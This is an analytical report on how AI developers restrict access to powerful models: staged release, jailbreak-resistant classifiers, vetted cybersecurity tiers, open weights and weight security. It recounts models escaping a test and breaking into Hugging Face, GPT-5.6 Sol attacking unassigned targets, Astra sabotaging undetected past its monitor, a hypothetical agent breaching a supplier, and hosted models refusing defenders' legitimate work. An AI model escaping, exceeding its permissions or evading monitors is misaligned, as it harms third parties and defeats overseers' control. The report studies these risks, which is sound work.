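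*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed that researchers in especially sensitive areas assess the risks before publishing, and that they sometimes share results only with trusted institutions. It also discussed "central access", a form of structured access in which the provider could limit how fast anyone used a capability and prohibit malicious use in its terms. These measures would do little about a misaligned machine. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the paper's co-authors, had also worked on that problem, having earlier designed the confinement protocol of safe questions.

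Two months later OpenAI put both concerns into its charter, a statement of its operating principles. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It did not explain how much of the reduction would be due to attackers and how much to dangerous machines. Like Bostrom, it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. It also promised to keep sharing research on safety, policy and standards, and said this would become more important.

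The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found, went furthest in withholding research that year, for reasons that had little to do with attackers. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep them internal unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

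MIRI was trying to understand intelligence well enough that people could build an AI with the right goals. Soares used two comparisons to explain the risk of publishing this work. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that can. If MIRI's discoveries were more like probability theory, publishing them might help other developers build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to align it. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a given insight would be.

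The policy was also meant to help MIRI's researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. Soares added that half-formed work was of little use to outsiders and took time to explain. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit staff, raise money, get useful criticism and work with outside researchers. These drawbacks mostly affected people who shared MIRI's concerns. The benefits are hard to judge because outsiders cannot check whether an unpublished idea was dangerous, and the evidence that secrecy helped researchers think came from the researchers themselves.

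Soares also accepted that the secrecy policy would matter less if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence the field.

In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called MIRI's move to secrecy useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences. Less than three months later, OpenAI began its own experiment in withholding work.

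### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening, the model could continue it for a page or more in fairly coherent English, although it usually took a few attempts and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. All of these required a person with bad intentions, and nobody suggested that GPT-2 itself might try to do harm.

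OpenAI therefore withheld the weights, training data and training code, and published a much smaller model and a technical paper on its methods. This kept the full model from spammers, but the paper still described the methods that a careless builder of the kind Alexander feared would want. MIRI, which had no product to misuse, had made the opposite choice and kept its ideas private. OpenAI also pointed out that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI that nobody could control research on them without slowing the whole field.

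In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects of each. It shared the larger versions early with selected research partners under a legal agreement. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text generated by three of the four sizes.

| Release | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility, out of 10 |
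|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Between releases, OpenAI looked for evidence that people were misusing the published versions. It also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, what beneficial uses they were finding, and how soon other groups might train and publish a similar model. If OpenAI had found evidence of harm, it could have withheld the next version, but people would still have had the weights they had already downloaded.

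The partners' research gave some grounds for concern. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had selected the samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained versions of the model on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that these versions could produce synthetic propaganda. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but the one it built caught about 95% of the full model's text. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would produce 50,000 false alarms per million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

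OpenAI released the full model, with its code and weights, on 5 November (Synced, 2019). It had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its search was also a limited test because it expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text improved, so spammers who had no use for the half-size model might still have wanted the full one.

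OpenAI's better reason for releasing the full model was that it scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the half-size version, so publishing it seemed to add little risk. But the half-size version, which OpenAI had released in August, had scored 0.65 points higher than the version before it. If credible text was the danger, OpenAI had released most of it before the last stage began.

### Hype, delay and precedent

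Many experts had thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics in language processing had reacted largely negatively, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model, but criticised how it handled the announcement and warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for a full release and described a flurry of press reports about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release".

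Other critics compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had long allowed people to fake photographs. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The evidence from 2019 mostly supports the sceptics about GPT-2 itself, since nobody reported the wave of automated deception that the announcement had described. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to check, because in February OpenAI did not yet know how people would use such a model, and a few months' delay was minor compared with the harm it feared.

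The charge that the delay was pointless is harder to answer. OpenAI had said in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. The chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. None of these groups had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, so the delay still kept such a model from people who could not train their own. That was no longer true by November, because others had released larger models since August.

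OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give developers of more powerful models a "test case" of a complete staged release. It had also called the original decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and compared it to debates in biotechnology and computer security about when to publish dangerous findings. On this view, the staged release was worthwhile even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous, because a developer that waited for a truly dangerous model before learning how to withhold one might have no procedure, partners or agreement with its competitors.

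The release had some success as a precedent. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, held back its large version of GPT-2, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with a similar model called Grover. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model. But these groups cooperated voluntarily, and any one of them could have ended the experiment by publishing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that some people still recommended staged release four years later, but also describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days.

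OpenAI's reasoning still included fear of the machine itself. Its GPT-2 announcement quoted the charter's sentence about "safety and security concerns" and suggested that the model might be an early case of them. Of the people credited on the announcement, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage had helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and Sutskever had argued in 2016 for withholding science from anyone who might build an unsafe AI. All four could support a staged release, but it still ended with the weights publicly available. OpenAI offered its next large language model, GPT-3, to customers as a hosted service instead.

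## Controlling who may use a model

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to approved customers in June 2020. Limiting access this way suited its business, but the company also feared that people would use a downloadable model to mass-produce disinformation. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treated the GPT-3 release as an early example of a method that other developers could adopt and improve.

A model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can read and copy, and on the right computer they can also use it to write an essay. A developer who publishes the file gives away both the information and the tool. A hosted service lets the developer keep the file private while allowing people to use the model in certain ways.

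Shevlane thought withholding information was a poor way to control how people used a model. Researchers at Microsoft had worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full. No partial release could have limited people to uses the researchers approved of. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had a similar defect, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at deception.

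Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes and how often. The developer can build them into the model, by training it to refuse some requests, or into the procedure for granting access, by vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or reverse engineering the model, which would let them bypass the use controls.

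A hosted service makes both kinds of control easier. OpenAI generally allowed some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged others, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also change these rules later. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents the ability to withdraw a hosted model as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once they are irreversible.

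Shevlane also looked at ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as making the weights work well only with a secret key. He called this an uphill struggle but sometimes necessary, for example in a self-driving car, which can't rely on an internet connection.

Hosting makes a model harder for outsiders to study. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send the developer a program that examines the model's internals and get back only the results. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, also recommend agreed levels of access for outside evaluators, so that security worries do not stop safety tests.

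### One request through the filters

An attacker might ask for code that breaks into a web server through a recently published flaw, but so might an administrator who wants to check that a repair worked.

The service first looks up the account. The developer may have asked for proof of identity, capped the number of requests or marked the account as suspicious. OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). An attacker can get past this check with a stolen account or a convincing cover story.

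Next, the model itself may refuse, because its developer has trained it to decline certain kinds of help. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the higher rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can also switch tricks.

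Developers therefore add classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that passed any flagged request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on forbidden requests in general, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch attackers before they use one at scale.

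That plan depends on logs. An attacker can split a job into small requests that each look harmless, so the developer has to compare requests over time. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. Logs help only if a person or program notices the pattern, and keeping them reduces customers' privacy somewhat.

Finally, the developer can close the account. Shevlane was right that a developer can revoke access to a hosted model, but the attacker may open another account, and will still have whatever the model has already written, including any working malicious software.

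Duan, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, add two measures that apply before a user makes any request. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data and test a model before release to decide how strict its safeguards should be. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, reviews the available methods and finds none fully reliable.

Stricter classifiers would stop more attackers but also more administrators. As with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 text, a small error rate produces many false alarms. If one in 1,000 people asking security questions is an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of attackers but wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else, about 98% of the people it blocks will be honest. These error rates are optimistic for the web-server request, because an attacker and an administrator may type exactly the same words. The developer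 can then tell them apart only with information from outside the conversation.

### Project Glasswing

Vetted-user tiers supply that information. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied the company's precautions to how dangerous its models were, allowed for such a tier. Its "tiered access" clause let Anthropic, in limited cases, give vetted users a model with capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm. The users needed a legitimate purpose that could not be separated from the harmful capability, and Anthropic had to be able to arrange adequate precautions and oversight.

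Anthropic applied the idea on a large scale on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The nearly 50 partners included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

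Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and because other developers would soon have similar models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that Anthropic had asked to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

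Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. Critics had accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2. This time outsiders could check some of the evidence. Willison traced one repair in the operating system OpenBSD to 27-year-old code, and maintainers of other widely used software reported a recent surge in good AI-written bug reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws.

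The delay also had a clearer purpose than the one in 2019. It gave software makers time to repair flaws before attackers found them, whereas no similar repair could protect the public from fake news articles. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. Until the flaws are patched, a list of them would be valuable to attackers.

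On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It had roughly 200 partners, but thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

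Anthropic limited Mythos to a small set of users, but other people still gained access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed where the model was located online, using information that hackers had taken from another company, and was still using the model two weeks later. *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026) says the group did not use it for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

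If the account is accurate, the group gained access to the model without jailbreaking it or stealing its weights. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, called the leak "bound to happen", because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he gave was how easy this intrusion had been.

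### Fable and Mythos

In April, Anthropic had withheld an entire model because of what it could do in one field. It took a narrower approach on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, for which Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity safeguards. (A US export order interrupted access to both versions that month.)

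The safeguards can be removed separately. Under Anthropic's planned biology programme, a vetted researcher would get the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place. The researcher would gain no help with breaking into computers, which a biologist doesn't need.

The safeguards also affected ordinary users. Anthropic said the classifiers would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Fable 5 would pass most of a biologist's requests to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

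Anthropic later relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards. With Fable 5.1, they blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that drop came from letting the public use the model to find flaws, though not to write attacks that exploit them, so not all of it reflects classifiers getting better at telling honest people from attackers. Anthropic kept the split between versions in November, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted one through the verification programmes described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

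A developer can also share what a model produces without letting people talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains how business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model for an attack. Yampolskiy's protocol of safe questions also limited what people could ask, but its purpose was to protect them from the machine, while Anthropic's restriction guards against the person asking. Anthropic still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's.

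### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI had been offering approved defenders fewer refusals through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a published flaw in web software. When a user asked for code demonstrating an attack on the flaw, the default version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool for detecting vulnerable systems. The version for approved defenders wrote the demonstration but refused to try it on a live website. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and ran it successfully on a test system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable.

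In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for people whose authorised work includes developing attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
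|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model completed hardly any more of the riskiest requests without them. Nearly all its refusals of those requests came from its training, so OpenAI had to train another version for Daybreak Red.

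OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and has them state that their work is authorised. From September it also required individual members to log in with a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal. These checks give OpenAI good evidence of who is using the model but weaker evidence of whose computers that person is attacking, for which it relies partly on the person's word.

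OpenAI tightened the limits with Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later but initially restricted the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

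By late November, OpenAI offered its newest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with reduced refusals only to organisations in Daybreak Red, a tier for which individuals could not apply. GPT-6 Cyber required both membership of that tier and a separate approval. Members could not pass their access on to customers, and buying a contract did not guarantee approval.

### The cost of refusing defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models. The best-documented case had occurred a month earlier at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the industry and had once held back its own large version of GPT-2.

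An autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own models, which had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's staff needed to reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers. Using AI, they finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

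Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) carried the same account. The account comes from Hugging Face, which was the victim and also has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it distributes them. But the company said explicitly that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an emergency. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

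A vetted tier might have prevented the refusals. OpenAI's programme already covered the analysis of malicious software, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to it only after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). A company that discovers a break-in at the weekend can't wait for an application review. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on defenders to enrol in advance than against vetting itself. Even good enrolment would not have met the other need, to keep the data in-house.

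Vetting also has not solved the problem for defenders outside the top tier. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI conceded Astra's limits would block some legitimate work to repair flaws.

### The case for open weights

Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to use GLM-5.2, and this independence is the main argument for open-weight models. Their users can work in private, adapt a model to an unusual task and study its internals, and no company can cut off their access. Attackers benefit from the same properties, so anyone arguing about whether to release a particular model has to compare the harm it would add with the benefit.

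In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors proposed a way to do the first half of this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They suggested assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the harm people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as search engines. If a gang can already write convincing fraudulent emails, an open model that writes them equally well adds little risk. They said an analyst should name a specific threat, establish how common the harm already is and how well existing defences work, and then look for evidence that the open model makes the harm worse. The analyst should also consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions.

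The co-authors found that most existing studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, so there was too little evidence to determine how much risk open models added. In their own examples, they judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, but the risk from fake sexual images of real people to be substantial.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from 2024. By the same test, publishing the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have carried a high marginal risk, since the model had written 181 working attacks while its predecessor had written two. That risk could fall once several developers have equally capable models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. The case for withholding any one of them would then be weaker, because attackers could use another.

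The test can miss harm that builds up over several releases, because a developer naturally compares a new model with whatever is already available, including the last open model. If each of ten releases raises the expected harm by 5%, each increase looks modest, but together they raise it by 63%. Nobody can undo the early releases after noticing the total. The test works better if the analyst also asks how much harm the whole series will add.

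The benefit of open weights also depends on what else defenders can use. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face a great deal because the hosted models had refused its requests, and it would have helped less if they had answered. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement that OpenAI published. Open weights are one way to provide that access. Faster vetting of users, or products that return only fixes, could provide some of it while giving attackers less help.

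Supporters of open weights also object that structured access puts too much power in the hands of developers. Shevlane replied that downloading a model lets people use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that wide availability doesn't necessarily help the weak. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee with a copy of workplace surveillance software can't use it to monitor the boss.

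These replies weaken the claim that openness spreads power, but they don't show that developers will choose their customers well. Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to set the rules. In 2026 developers still made most decisions, though Anthropic consulted the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and pointed out that selective access let the companies sell a capability they called too dangerous for general use. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A commercial motive gives a developer a reason to prefer customers who pay well over those who most need protection, even if the danger is real.

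### An honest user with a misaligned model

Even perfect vetting of users would not stop an AI agent from exceeding its permissions while working for a legitimate user. For example, a hospital's security team might prove its identity, log in with a physical key and ask an agent to test the hospital's own network. The agent could find that the quickest route runs through a supplier's computers and break into them, although nobody gave it permission.

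When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it planned separately for malicious people using the model and for the model taking unauthorised actions "even in the absence of a malicious user". Vetting customers does nothing to prevent the second danger. Anthropic expected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be about equally well aligned, since they are the same underlying model. A vetted customer who switches to the one that refuses less should therefore not expect it to behave better.

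Vetting can even make this danger worse if approved users get fewer safeguards, because a safeguard against misuse may also restrain the model itself. Daybreak Blue, for example, removes some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for approved users. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets instead of its assigned task in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI told the model to develop attacks in these tests, so 56% is not a rate for ordinary use. But OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face.

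OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". It advised Daybreak customers, who had already been vetted for access, to confine the models in sandboxes, away from the open internet and sensitive systems, and to review what they do.

With Astra, OpenAI took on part of that job itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a monitor that covers every outside customer whose copy of the model uses tools. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. The monitor can fail too. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when OpenAI's testers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage without being caught.

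## Protecting model weights against theft and escape

A developer can check a customer's identity, refuse a request or stop an agent only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Those controls do not apply to a copy of the weights running elsewhere, and the model's safety training offers little protection. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said that someone could almost certainly remove this training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. Anthropic used the term "containment risks" both for a person stealing the weights and for the model sending a copy out of the company.

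### Theft and escape under one heading

Anthropic modelled its policy loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions. A program that only played chess was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 would apply to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach that level before the precautions were ready.

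At each level, Anthropic distinguished deployment risks from containment risks. Deployment risks come from using a model and include misuse by customers or Anthropic's staff. Containment risks come "from merely possessing" a model. Anthropic's examples were a model that could help a thief produce weapons of mass destruction and one that "autonomously escapes during internal use". Anthropic's "containment" therefore covered both restricting access to stop the thief and confining the model to stop the escape.

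It was practical to group theft and escape because both can happen before a model has any customers. Anthropic therefore had to put its containment measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, whereas the deployment measures could wait until the model was about to be used.

But the ASL-3 containment measures themselves "primarily concern security". Anthropic would make the weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal, and expensive for states to steal. It would tell employees about its training methods only if they needed to know. It would also work out the warning signs of the next level, ASL-4. None of these measures dealt specifically with a model trying to escape.

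Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to keep itself running in the outside world and was "unlikely to overcome even simple security measures" guarding its weights. A thief would get past those measures and could keep the model running. Anthropic saw a significant risk that the thief would then use the model as a weapon. It also saw a small risk that better training techniques would later enable the stolen model to survive and spread without help, which was the closest thing to an escape that the ASL-3 measures addressed.

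Anthropic planned to test whether models could replicate themselves, and drafted five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and use it to spread an AI agent across a small network. The evaluators would then shut down the original machine and check whether the agent kept running elsewhere. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

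These tasks tested what a model could do once it was free. The model started each task with a command line connected to the internet, and the machines the worm had to infect used passwords such as "password". A model that failed such easy tasks would be unlikely to break out of a guarded data centre. But passing would show only that a model could spread on badly protected machines, so Anthropic would need a different test to support the claim that it could not beat simple security.

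Anthropic took some precautions against a misbehaving ASL-3 model, but classified them as deployment measures. It would log all model inputs and outputs during internal use, including training, and keep the logs for at least 30 days. Staff or software would check the logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". This is a sensible way to look for the beginnings of an escape, although logging can't itself prevent one.

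Anthropic expected ASL-4 to require much more. Its tentative sketch called for making theft prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from many employees "and the model itself". Software would monitor for attempts to copy the weights out or tamper with training, and an alarm would trigger a shutdown. Anthropic would also need positive evidence that its models would not strategically undermine its safety measures. In 2023, Anthropic had therefore postponed most of the work of confining a model until models were more capable.

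### RAND's five security levels

Anthropic based its security commitments on *Securing AI Model Weights* before RAND published the study in May 2024. In it, Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories.

Most of the categories of attack apply to any company with a valuable secret. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, log in with stolen passwords, or subvert or bypass the system that controls access. Attackers can also tap networks and data stores, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe and blackmail employees. The remaining category covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. A company can't rely on one strong defence against all of these. Encrypting the weights protects them if someone steals a disk, but not if someone bribes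 an engineer who has the key.

RAND then defined five security levels, each by the attacker that a company's defences should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
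| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years | $1 billion |

The budgets are rough upper limits. The budget grows only tenfold from SL3 to SL4, but the attacker also gains a state's powers, such as legal protection and the ability to intercept communications.

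RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights. It judged that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Defining a security level by the attackers it should stop has an advantage over a checklist, because a company can install every item on a list and still be easy to steal from. But it also makes a company's claims hard to verify. If a company has never detected a theft, its security may be excellent, its detection may be poor, or no capable attacker may have tried.

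All five levels describe human attackers, and a misaligned model does not clearly fit any of them. An AI agent might find software flaws faster than a crime syndicate but have no budget, no premises and nobody to send to a data centre. Yet it may already have permission to run code on the developer's machines, which an outside attacker would spend months trying to get. Good security against theft should make it harder for the model to copy its own weights out, but a rating of SL3 or SL4 does not indicate how much harder.

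### From containment to ASL-3 security

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024 and replaced the containment measures with a "Security Standard". In the version that took effect on 14 May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), this standard protects models from "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise by malicious actors". The definition no longer includes escape by the model itself. Anthropic mentions an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals only as an example of future risks that might lead it to refine the framework.

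The October 2024 rewrite also changed how Anthropic would respond if a model became able to replicate itself. That ability would no longer automatically require ASL-3 precautions, but Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first chose as the trigger was not dangerous enough to justify more than that.

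Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. By 2025, a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic would require ASL-3 security. Anthropic would also have to identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. The explanation could cite evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, and precautions such as monitoring. The policy still covered misalignment, but now separately from the protection of weights.

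Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

The standard covered political hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some of Anthropic's employees. It also covered state programmes that attack many targets with general methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop attacks based on unknown software flaws. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected that the model would not make them much more dangerous, and it planned further tests to confirm this.

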